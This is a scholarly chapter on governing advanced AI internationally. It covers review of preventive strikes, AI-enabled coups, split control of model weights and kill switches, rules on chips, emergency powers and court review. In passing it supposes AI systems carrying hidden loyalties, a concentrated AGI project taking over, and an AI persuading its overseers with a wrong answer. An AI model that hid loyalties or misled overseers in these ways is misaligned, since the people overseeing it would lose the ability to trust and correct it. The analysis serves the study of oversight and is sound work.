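An authority without an army can still set rules for states that use their own. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed such rules for preventive force, which means attacking to stop a serious harm that is not yet imminent. They made their proposal in 2004, a year after the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

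Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, a government that wants to attack must first present its evidence to other states and ask for approval. It must also agree in advance to accept the verdict of an impartial commission, which investigates after the attack. If the commission finds that the attack was unjustified, the attacker pays penalties, including compensation. If it finds the attack justified, states that had opposed it must help with the costs. Buchanan and Keohane considered removing the Security Council's veto for these decisions, and allowing a coalition of democracies to decide if the Council failed to act.

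Suppose a government claims that its neighbour is training a forbidden model in an old mine, and shows the Council satellite images of waste heat and records of missing chips. The Council could ask for an inspection before voting on an attack, and a refusal would strengthen the accusation. Requesting an inspection first would expose weak evidence, but it would also warn the neighbour, which could copy the model elsewhere while diplomats argued.

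The second review would be harder than in Iraq, where investigators could look for stores of chemical weapons. Bombs might destroy the chips and the records of their use. Even if some chips survived, the commission might not be able to tell whether they had been training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. The Council could reduce this problem by approving only operations that cut off the power or captured the site intact. Such operations would be riskier for the soldiers, and a government with a strong army could probably prevent them.

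The size of the penalty also affects how sure an attacker must be before it strikes. Suppose that stopping a forbidden run is worth $30 billion to the attacker, hitting a harmless site is worth nothing, and the penalty for a mistake is $20 billion. Leaving aside the cost of the operation, the attacker expects to gain from a strike if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the site is hosting a forbidden run. A penalty of $120 billion would raise that threshold to 80%.

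The same penalty would have less effect on a dishonest government. If its own companies would gain $50 billion from the destruction of a competitor's data centre, it could lie about the evidence, pay $20 billion and still leave its country $30 billion better off. Much larger penalties would prevent this but might also discourage an honest government from stopping a real danger. Making opponents share the costs of a justified attack would partly offset that discouragement.

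Someone also has to collect the money. A small country might pay because it fears sanctions, but the United States or China could refuse. Members could require a large deposit before they approve an attack, but that would help only if the government planning the attack asked for their approval.

### When AI replaces people who can refuse

All these designs assume that an armed force is made up of people, some of whom may refuse an unlawful order. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

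Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials. If AI systems can fight, police the streets and run government offices, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. They describe three main dangers. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might go undetected until the systems controlled important weapons. A few people could also have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning a coup, producing weapons or hacking.

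Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would probably make a coup easier to attempt, because the general would have fewer people to recruit and fewer who might betray him. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this would be a lower cost of attempting a coup. With the values they used, an army facing a threat of 4 stays loyal up to a strength of about 4.5. If the cost fell from 0.30 to 0.10, that limit would drop to about 1.6, and the authority would have to accept a much weaker army or a much greater risk of a coup.

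Machines might also be better than people at refusing unlawful orders. Soldiers have carried out many such orders, often because they feared punishment. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building AI systems that follow the law and won't help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties, and making sure no single person controls a government's military AI. If that worked, a robot army could be safer than a human one. But researchers don't yet have a reliable way to find a well-hidden loyalty, and anyone who can retrain the systems can also remove their willingness to refuse. The argument identifies ways a coup could happen but doesn't show how likely one is.

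Automating a world force would weaken the protection that Clark and Sohn wanted from the 3% rule. Troops from dozens of countries are unlikely to join the same plot, but if 100,000 drones run the same software, one update could put them all under someone else's control. Members would need to know who wrote the software and who could change it, and to retest it after every update.

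## Divided control of chips, keys and model weights

A rule that forbids anyone from acting alone to change an army's software works only while the people with access obey it. Engineers can make the rule much harder to break by dividing the access. If a computer needs codes from six governments before it will install an update, a disloyal general can't install one with only one government's code. AI developers could protect chips and model weights in a similar way. This would matter most in a joint project, an AI development programme that several governments own and run together, because the project might become more powerful than any of them.

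### How a laboratory could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Its bar for AGI is higher than the one Bullock and colleagues use, since a system must do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The argument runs as follows:

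1. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow. The most obvious choice is to give its governing board the final say, including over unclear cases and later changes. The board would then control the AGI and the systems that came after it.
2. AI systems that can do AI research may improve each other very quickly, a process called an intelligence explosion. If it is large enough, the project soon has a superintelligence and a lead that nobody can overcome. It might automate 99% of the economy, build an army very fast or disarm other countries without bloodshed.
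3. The project then decides what happens to the world. It could hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so.

The argument depends on the AGI doing what the board wants, which researchers don't yet know how to guarantee. Progress also has to be fast, last a long time and need little help from outside the project, and rivals have to fail to intervene in time. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but accepts that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated one would be. Bottlenecks might also slow progress enough for competitors to catch up and existing governments to cope.

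Outside control also depends on who develops the AI. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government can watch it and take it over. A single government's project is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, until that government shared the weights. A coalition might include those countries, which would leave outsiders with little leverage. A jointly owned project therefore needs stronger internal controls.

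Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, because if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It also wants fixed voting shares, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating digital citizens. It calls these conclusions "weakly held". It claims only that the world-government scenario makes such features more desirable, and other considerations could outweigh this.

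### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these preferences into a design called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The note describes itself as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it, partly because an intelligence explosion driven by software alone might be fairly weak.

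The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. The founders would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need approval for any training run outside the project above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training.

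Several features are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project:

- Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
- The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down.
- The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders. Unlocking them would take the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.
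- The treaty would be interim. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

#### Counting the votes

Each member's voting power matches its share of the equity. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages.

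Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, so the United States can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. The United States and all the other founders together have 67%, just over the 66.7% required. The other founders average less than 2% each, but if one of average size refused, the United States would need votes from non-founders. No decision can pass without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48%.

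Companies may buy equity, but it carries no vote. Each share they buy therefore reduces the total number of votes and makes each remaining vote a larger fraction of that total. The table assumes that all equity held by countries carries votes.

| Buyers of the 23% | Equity with votes | United States alone | United States and all other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 52% | 67% |
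| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Companies only | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |

Once companies owned 22 of the 23 points, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. It might also have two-thirds from the start, if unsold equity doesn't count.

Forethought guards against this in its summary by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement. Major decisions include choosing the AI company, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty, so a United States that could pass them alone could lawfully abolish the kill switches. Restoring the requirement would fix this, but the United States could still block any vote to enforce the agreement against itself, and the other founders would then have only the switches and the split weights to rely on.

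The interim term offers less protection than it seems to. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that the United States had 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, though important decisions needed larger majorities. The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969 and the new agreements took effect in 1973. Its lead in satellites did not let the United States dictate terms, but whoever controlled an AGI project might be able to ignore such a promise five years after AGI. The draft treaty also does not specify what happens if the talks fail.

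### Keys that nobody holds alone

Mathematicians already know how to split a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. An engineer chooses a line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line, so any two holders can find the key. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it can have any value at x = 0. Requiring six of nine holders takes a curve that six points determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that reveals nothing about the key to anyone with too few points.

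The number of pieces required determines which mistakes are likely. Suppose that each of the nine founders independently has a 10% chance of being captured and a 10% chance of refusing a justified request. A founder is captured when someone who wants to misuse the model gets control of that founder's piece. The chance that exactly six are captured is 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³, where 84 is the number of ways to choose six founders from nine. Adding the much smaller chances for seven, eight and nine gives a chance of about 0.006% that at least six are captured.

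| Pieces needed | Chance that misusers can unlock the model | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | One in a billion |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | One in a billion | 61% |

Requiring six founders to unlock the weights is sensible, since misuse could be far worse than delay. The kill switches are more doubtful. If any one founder can stop everything, and each has a 10% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 61%. Requiring three founders would reduce this to 5.3%. Three would probably still agree to a justified shutdown. Even if each founder had a 50% chance of refusing, at least three would agree in 91% of cases.

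These figures assume that each founder's risk of capture is independent of the others', which is doubtful. The Five Eyes countries share intelligence, so one false report could mislead all of them. The other founders also depend on the United States for much of their security, and it could press several of them at once. If the Five Eyes acted as one, with a 10% chance of capture, misusers who captured them would need only one of the other four founders. The chance of misuse would then be 3.4%, more than 500 times the figure in the table. A flaw in the device that stores the pieces could be worse, because it might expose all nine. Giving some pieces to countries outside the alliance, such as India or Brazil, would help more than adding another close ally.

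Splitting the key protects a model only while it is in storage. To run the model, a data centre usually has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the machines might then be able to copy them.

It is also unclear whether the United States would accept the kill switches. Forethought offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips located in its country, the other eight founders together could destroy half of the project's chips, and the United States would keep the rest.

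### Who may change the rules inside a chip

Governments could also build limits into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip to check whether a computation follows a set of rules, with a secure enclosure to protect both from tampering. Such a chip could stop a training run from continuing past a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

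The rules would need updating as AI changed, so whoever could update them would control the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, start from a simple arrangement in which a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any new rules with their cryptographic keys. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and chips lock if their owners haven't installed a valid replacement. If the approvers can't all agree on new rules, a majority can extend the existing ones. Under this system, an international authority's staff could draft an update but not impose it.

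Requiring unanimity prevents a majority from writing rules against one member, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only its companies use. But it also means the rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. Expiry keeps a state from staying on old, looser rules, but without extensions any approver could extract concessions by threatening not to sign. An approver that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips.

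If one signature were enough to extend the existing rules, a state could accept stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres. If two of the three approvers had to sign, any two could refuse until the third gave in to their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they are running, and that the device holding each approver's key could number its signatures so that it could not sign two conflicting versions.

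A voting system could replace unanimity, but any major state without a veto would fear that the others might combine against it. Limits on future rules would make giving up the veto easier to accept. Chips could be designed to always allow small computations, a guarantee Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, or to accept only changes that loosen the rules. But the guarantee would be technically very hard to provide in early versions, and rules that can only be loosened couldn't be tightened in response to a newly discovered danger.

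Approvers also have to trust whoever designs the hardware. Researchers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor and put both in every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit a forbidden run, but a hidden command in either processor could probably still lock every chip by forcing a disagreement.

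The worst case is a state that finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then blocks repairs, so that it alone is free of them. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare such agreements with ones that verify compliance but leave the chips unrestricted. A state keeps to an agreement as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

Suppose continued cooperation is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. A state then gains by cheating only if the first state to cheat has more than a 74% chance of going on to win. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%.

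Verification alone keeps p close to 50%, because the other side can resume training as soon as it detects cheating. If the other side's chips are still locked, p might be 90%, and cheating would be worthwhile in both examples. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than agreements that lock chips, although any member could abandon one overnight. In their model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, which makes both kinds of agreement look somewhat safer than they are.

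### Letting a minority stop the machines

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would go further than Forethought and put most frontier compute under one international organisation, in a few closely monitored sites. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance has less reason to make one. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would make the means of stopping a project part of an agreed system.

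The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher steps would require larger majorities. Members could also stop the organisation. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off computing sites remotely, though the founders might set the figure higher. If the organisation had been captured, a state with missiles could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities to limit deaths. The 1946 plan for atomic plants similarly kept the most dangerous property within reach of national armies.

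With nine members, a 30% threshold would require three of them to trigger a shutdown. If wrongful shutdowns are a serious risk, that is a better rule than Forethought's, which lets a single founder trigger one. The strategy is also fairer to populous countries, because it would gradually allocate computing power by population and need as well as existing strength. However, the organisation's reach would keep growing, because better algorithms would force more research to move into its sites.

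Once hospitals and power grids depended on AI, a minority of members with an off switch could threaten a shutdown, for example to win a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to reduce this danger by separating chips for research from chips that run finished models. States could keep a veto over research while hospitals used chips with fixed rules that nobody could withdraw. The missiles are a much cruder check. Few countries have suitable ones, and using them on the territory of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war.

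### Seizure and theft

American troops could occupy the half of Forethought's project that is in the United States. The kill switches are mainly meant for this case, but soldiers could cut the cable before a shutdown signal arrived. Seized chips would be harder to use if they stopped working unless they received a newly signed licence at regular intervals. Three-month licences could give the occupiers enough time to finish a major training run, but with daily licences, a broken cable or a slow official could halt the project.

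Who can sign the licences also matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that users would lose the use of their chips only if all of those states refused. That protects users from a hostile government, but it would also let the United States license data centres it had seized. To prevent this, the chips would have to require signatures from several countries, which would make users depend on more governments. Even then, engineers with physical access to the chips and plenty of time might get through the enclosures.

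Theft could defeat most of these controls at once, because a stolen copy of a model can run without the founders' permission. Forethought therefore wants very strong security, and accepts that involving more countries could make secrets harder to keep. Controlled chips could block unauthorised models, but thieves could use older chips without these controls.

### Those without a key

The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population. China could join later, but as a non-founder it would hold no piece of the weights and no kill switch. Taiwan would not be a founder either, despite its chip factories, because excluding it might make China more willing to join. Forethought calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

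Countries in good standing would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would decide which countries were in good standing, and a country that lost that status would lose all AI-related trade. Enforcing the promise would count as a major decision, so the United States could also block that.

Forethought argues that widening the coalition would add little. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than 100. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are reasons to worry about who governs, but a Nigerian or an Indonesian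 could still object that the founders would decide their future. Non-founders could at least hold some of the pieces needed to unlock the weights, which would give them a check on the project without a majority of its votes.

### Overseers who can't judge the system

Holding a key gives someone the authority to decide but doesn't help them decide well. Rost warns that a far more capable AI system could understand its overseers much better than they understood it, reversing the usual relationship. A superintelligent system with governing powers fails four of the six tests that Rost sets for it. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two may need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its decisions.

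One of Rost's requirements is that overriding the system must not depend on abilities the overseers lack. A kill switch partly meets this requirement, since anyone can turn off a power supply, but knowing when to do so may take expertise that no government has. The nine founders might all rely on the same tests, or on the AI system's own account of its work. One persuasive wrong answer could then lead all nine to sign, and the 0.006% estimate for the chance of misuse would no longer be valid.

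Permission that expires would help, because the founders could stop the system by declining to renew, without proving that it was dangerous. They would still need their own evaluators and have to be willing to let permission lapse when those evaluators could not agree, even if the system was running much of their economies by then.

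## Emergency powers and review by courts

An authority can set a fixed date on which a permission or an order to stop expires. This limit is most useful in a crisis, when an authority is most likely to exceed its mandate and its members are least likely to object. Emergency powers are those an authority uses in a crisis beyond its ordinary legal limits. National governments often keep their emergency powers after the danger has passed, and some international organisations have done the same.

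### How a crisis enlarges an authority

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) calls these sudden expansions "authority leaps". In a leap, an organisation openly claims that a threat leaves no time for normal procedure, then does something its mandate doesn't cover, such as taking over another body's task or overriding the rights of states or individuals. This differs from mission creep, in which an organisation's staff slowly take on more work while governments barely notice. After a leap, those who gained from the new power try to make it permanent, and those who lost try to reverse or limit it.

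The World Health Organization (WHO) went beyond its rules in 2003 during the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and deadly form of pneumonia that had appeared in China the previous November. The rules covered only a few known diseases, such as cholera and plague, and let WHO publish news of an outbreak only with the affected state's approval. In April it nevertheless advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong province. It later extended the warnings to ten areas, including parts of Canada, and publicly criticised China for withholding information.

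WHO had no mandate to issue these warnings, though some scholars think a generous reading of its constitution might allow them. The affected governments protested, but *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) reports that they also worked to meet WHO's medical criteria so that it would lift the warnings. SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it that summer.

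Governments had argued since the 1990s about how to update WHO's rules. After SARS they soon agreed, and in 2005 they wrote most of the new powers into the International Health Regulations. WHO's director-general can now declare an international health emergency and recommend how states should respond. She must consult a committee of experts, but she chooses its members and makes the final decision.

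Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a leap in an international organization's authority needs at least the tacit consent of its most powerful members, so any harm usually falls on others. During the euro crisis, for example, Germany and other creditor states wanted strict conditions on loans to Greece. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund imposed them, and by 2015 the lenders could block Greek economic legislation.

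Emergency powers are hard to remove, partly because the people who hold them often control the information that would show whether the danger has passed. Powerful members who benefit can also block a repeal, and judges may hesitate to strike down a measure during a crisis they don't fully understand. In 2012, during the euro crisis, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the eurozone's permanent bailout fund. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the court gave way to political pressure, although the judges may simply have found the fund lawful.

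### Which emergency powers last

Some organisations lose their new powers. Kreuder-Sonnen's 2019 book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, which he summarises in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, argues that the result depends on whether defenders can persuade others that the powers are proportionate, or opponents can persuade them that they are not. Defenders do better when the crisis still seems serious and the measures seem to work. Opponents do better when fear has faded and the measures violate rights that almost everyone accepts.

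WHO's next emergency weakened the defenders' case. In April 2009 its director-general declared an emergency over swine flu, on the advice of a committee whose members' names she kept secret. In early May, WHO removed severity from its public definition of a pandemic. In June it declared swine flu a pandemic, although the disease was no more severe than seasonal flu. The declaration triggered vaccine contracts that 11 European governments had signed in advance, and they bought large stocks they never used.

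When WHO published the experts' names in 2010, many turned out to have close ties to drug companies that had profited. A public inquiry by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly was highly critical. WHO's own review found no direct evidence that industry had influenced its decisions, but criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest. WHO's members endorsed the findings in 2012. In 2014, critics accused WHO of responding too slowly to Ebola. The earlier backlash may have made it more cautious, though budget cuts had also weakened it.

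The best evidence for the theory comes from two measures that the UN Security Council took after the attacks of 11 September 2001. First, Resolution 1373 ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and tighten its border controls. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but now it was in effect writing permanent law for the world. It passed similar resolutions in 2004, 2014 and 2017, despite early objections from countries such as Brazil, India and Pakistan. Second, the Council began using a list of suspected terrorists much more harshly, and later had to limit this practice. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their support can't explain why the Council had to limit only the second.

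E-International Relations attributes the success of the UN sanctions list's opponents to persuasion. The list punished individuals without a hearing, while Resolution 1373 mainly affected the sovereignty of states. But besides having better arguments, the list's opponents may also have won because judges supported them. Individuals could challenge the list in European courts, while governments that disliked Resolution 1373 had no comparable court.

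### The sanctions list

The Council created the list in 1999 for the Taliban and extended it a year later to Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. In late 2001, a government could add a suspect as follows:

1. It sent the name to a committee made up of the Council's 15 members.
2. The other members had 48 hours to object. If none did, the name went on the list.
3. Every UN member then had to freeze the suspect's money. From 2002 they also had to stop him from crossing their borders.

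The government that proposed a name for the list often gave the other committee members very little evidence, and nobody had to show the suspect any. He usually learned of the decision when his bank stopped serving him. Until December 2002, the rules made no exception for money for food or rent. To get off the list, he had to persuade his own government to take up his case, and any committee member could block his removal. In 2009, a Canadian judge compared the system to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities prosecute a man without telling him the charge.

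No court could review the committee's decision. The International Court of Justice doesn't hear cases brought by individuals, and the UN is immune from suit in national courts. A suspect could sue the government that had frozen his money, but the government would answer that the UN Charter required the freeze and overrode the country's other treaties.

#### The Kadi judgments

The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after the committee listed him in October 2001. Kadi sued, and in 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance dismissed his case. It held that reviewing the freeze would mean reviewing the Security Council's decision, which it could do only for breaches of the few rules that bind even the Council.

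The EU's highest court reversed this in September 2008. It said that it was reviewing an EU regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that every EU regulation had to respect fundamental rights. The EU had given Kadi no reasons and no hearing, so the court annulled the freeze but kept it in force for three months to let the EU correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

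A lower court annulled the second freeze in 2010. The highest court confirmed that ruling in July 2013, because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations. By then the UN committee had removed Kadi from the list, but his assets had been frozen for about 11 years.

The judgments could not bind the Security Council, but they meant that EU governments might break EU law by obeying it. This gave the Council a strong reason to improve its procedure. Friendly governments, human rights groups and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly were also pressing for change.

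#### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal. A listed person can apply directly, without a government's help. The Ombudsperson usually spends four months gathering information from governments and two months talking with the applicant, and can extend each stage by two months. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list today.

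Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone from the list, the person comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. This resembles the reverse-consensus rule for trade disputes, and it means a single government can no longer keep someone listed merely by objecting in the committee.

By the time of the office's 2024 report, the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 of them, which removed 66 individuals and 28 organisations from the list (United Nations, 2024). Earlier totals show that success has become less common (United Nations, 2018; United Nations, 2021).

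| Period | Cases decided | Removal granted | Removal refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to February 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| From then to the 2021 report | 14 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| From then to the 2024 report | 14 | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Total | 102 | 71 | 31 | 70% |

Some applicants may have cut their ties to terrorism after they were listed, so the high overall rate doesn't prove that 70% of these listings were wrong from the start. The rate could have declined because people with the strongest cases applied first, or because the office or the evidence has changed. Each later period had only 14 cases, so some of the decline may also be chance.

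The Ombudsperson still falls well short of a court. The office can't force a government to hand over intelligence, show applicants secret evidence or award them compensation. It covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so people under the UN's other sanctions can't use it. The office also depends on the UN to fill the post, which stayed empty for almost a year after one Ombudsperson left in August 2017.

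### Why organisations are immune, and what replaces a court

Founding treaties usually protect international organisations from lawsuits, for good reason. If any national court could hear cases against the UN, a host government could use its judges to pressure UN staff, and courts in different countries could issue contradictory orders. An AI authority would be particularly exposed to this, because a company could ask a friendly court at home to cancel a halt the authority had ordered.

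Immunity can leave people harmed by an organisation without compensation. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because of its immunity. But in 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that some organisations have only the narrower immunity of foreign governments, which doesn't cover certain commercial activities. The UN keeps its broader immunity because a separate treaty grants it.

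Organisations have created two main substitutes for court review. Internal tribunals hear employment disputes, so a UN official can challenge her dismissal, but outsiders such as a Haitian farmer can't bring a claim. Inspection panels are open to outsiders. Since 1993, people harmed by a World Bank project have been able to ask a three-member panel whether the Bank broke its own policies. The panel can investigate and publish its findings, but it can't stop the project or order compensation. The Bank's board, which approved the project, makes those decisions.

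Heupel, Hirschmann and Zürn (2017), in *International organisations and human rights*, examine when organisations adopt protections like these. They use ten case studies of UN and EU sanctions, UN and NATO peacekeeping, and lending by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They find that an organisation with direct power over people loses legitimacy in the public's eyes when it violates their rights. It then adopts protections to win that legitimacy back. This can happen in four ways:

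- Parliaments press their governments to demand protections. The US Congress did this for the World Bank's panel by threatening to withhold money.
- Courts demand them, as in the Kadi case.
- Campaign groups, middle powers and the weaker bodies within an organisation push for them together.
- An organisation copies another's protections before it has violated anyone's rights itself.

In *Protecting the individual from international authority*, a book based on the same case studies, Heupel and Zürn (2017) stress that as organisations have gained power to do good, they have also gained power to do harm. Ten cases can show how protections come about, but not how often harm goes uncorrected. Adopting a protection is also only a first step, as the limits on the World Bank's panel show.

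In the first three ways, somebody usually has to suffer before the rules improve, and the victims need influential allies. A large American AI company would have such allies from the first day of a halt, but a small laboratory in Nairobi or a researcher who lost her job because of the halt might wait years for them. The founders of an AI authority could avoid much of this by using the fourth way and copying the best existing protections into the treaty.

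### An immediate halt that a company can challenge

An AI authority with the power to halt a training run may need to act within hours, but it can decide later how long the halt will last. A company can save its partly trained model and continue later, so a short mistaken halt does much less harm than a long one.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen recommend separating the decision that an emergency exists from the decision about what to do. For an AI halt, a judge on call could confirm that the evidence points to one of the dangers named in the treaty, and the chief inspector could then choose the measures. This would delay the halt by a few hours, but it would stop the inspector from widening the definition of an emergency, as WHO appeared to do in 2009.

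Automatic expiry forces a new vote, but without other checks that vote can become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Expiry also works only if members can still enforce it when the date arrives, and this dependence is a weakness of the interim term in "Intelsat for AGI".

Requiring a larger vote for each renewal makes routine extension harder. South Africa's constitution initially limits a state of emergency to 21 days, lets a majority of the National Assembly extend it for up to three months, and requires 60% for any later extension. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed raising the threshold in steps to 80%. However, a dangerous AI model doesn't become safer just because six months have passed, and with an 80% threshold, 21 of the authority's 100 members could release it by blocking renewal of the emergency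 order. Members therefore need time to replace the order with an ordinary prohibition, which would require a full hearing but not a larger majority each time.

The number of votes matters too. Suppose members have a 90% chance of renewing a justified halt at each vote and a 40% chance of renewing a mistaken one, and each vote is independent. After three votes, a justified halt has a 73% chance of still being in force and a mistaken one 6%. After eight monthly votes, the figures fall to 43% and less than 0.1%. Frequent votes therefore end nearly all mistaken halts but also let many dangerous runs resume. Extra votes would have less effect in practice, since most governments would repeat their earlier choice.

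A review after a crisis can use evidence that nobody had at the time, much like the proposed review of preventive attacks. It comes too late to help the company during the halt, but it may make inspectors more careful next time. The reviewers should be independent of the people they judge. In the swine flu case, WHO's director-general appointed both the committee that advised her and the one that reviewed her decisions, and much of the pressure for change came from the outside inquiry.

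Compensation would directly help a company ordered to halt its work. If the company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a halt costs it $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million in two weeks. A nine-month halt would cost $1.3 billion, more than twice the annual regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI authority could hardly pay that, and fear of the bill might stop its inspectors from acting. Members could pay into a common fund that covers idle chips but not lost profits. A company that hid evidence should get nothing, and a government that knowingly supplied false evidence should repay the fund. Even full payment for the chips would not restore a lead over competitors that the company lost during the halt.

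These safeguards work best together, because each covers a different period. One possible timeline is as follows.

| Time | What happens | How the halt can end |
|---|---|---|
| First day | A judge confirms the emergency; the chief inspector orders the halt; the company saves its model | The judge finds the evidence insufficient |
| Day 2 | The company and its government receive written reasons and the evidence | The inspector withdraws the order |
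| Day 14 | Three other judges rule on the company's challenge | The judges lift it |
| Day 30 | Members vote on the first renewal | Fewer than 51 of 100 support it |
| Day 90 | Members vote on the second renewal | Fewer than 60 support it |
| Day 180 | Members vote on the last renewal | Fewer than 70 support it |
| Day 270 | The emergency power runs out | Members have not adopted an ordinary prohibition |
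| Within a year | Outside reviewers publish a report and decide on compensation | |

The halt continues by default for the first 30 days, so a dangerous run can't resume while the evidence is new just because governments are deadlocked. After that, the halt lapses unless enough members support it. Inspectors would have to stay on site throughout the halt to check that the chips remain idle and that nobody copies the model.

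The hearing on day 14 would be worth little if the company could not answer the evidence. Some of that evidence might have to stay secret because it comes from spies or describes how to misuse the model. The judges could let a lawyer with security clearance see it and argue for the company without revealing it to her client. Britain uses such lawyers in some national security cases. They are seriously handicapped because they usually can't ask the client about secret allegations he might be able to disprove.

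A credible hearing would also make national courts less likely to interfere. In 1986 Germany's constitutional court said it would not review European law for breaches of fundamental rights as long as the European court protected those rights about as well as the German court did. National judges could treat an AI authority the same way. If the authority's judges were independent and saw the evidence, a court in California or Beijing would have good reason to leave a halt in place. Without a hearing, it would have good reason to set the halt aside, as the EU's judges did with the EU's freeze on Kadi's assets, and the company might then resume its training run.

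## How member states control an authority, and how strong states capture it

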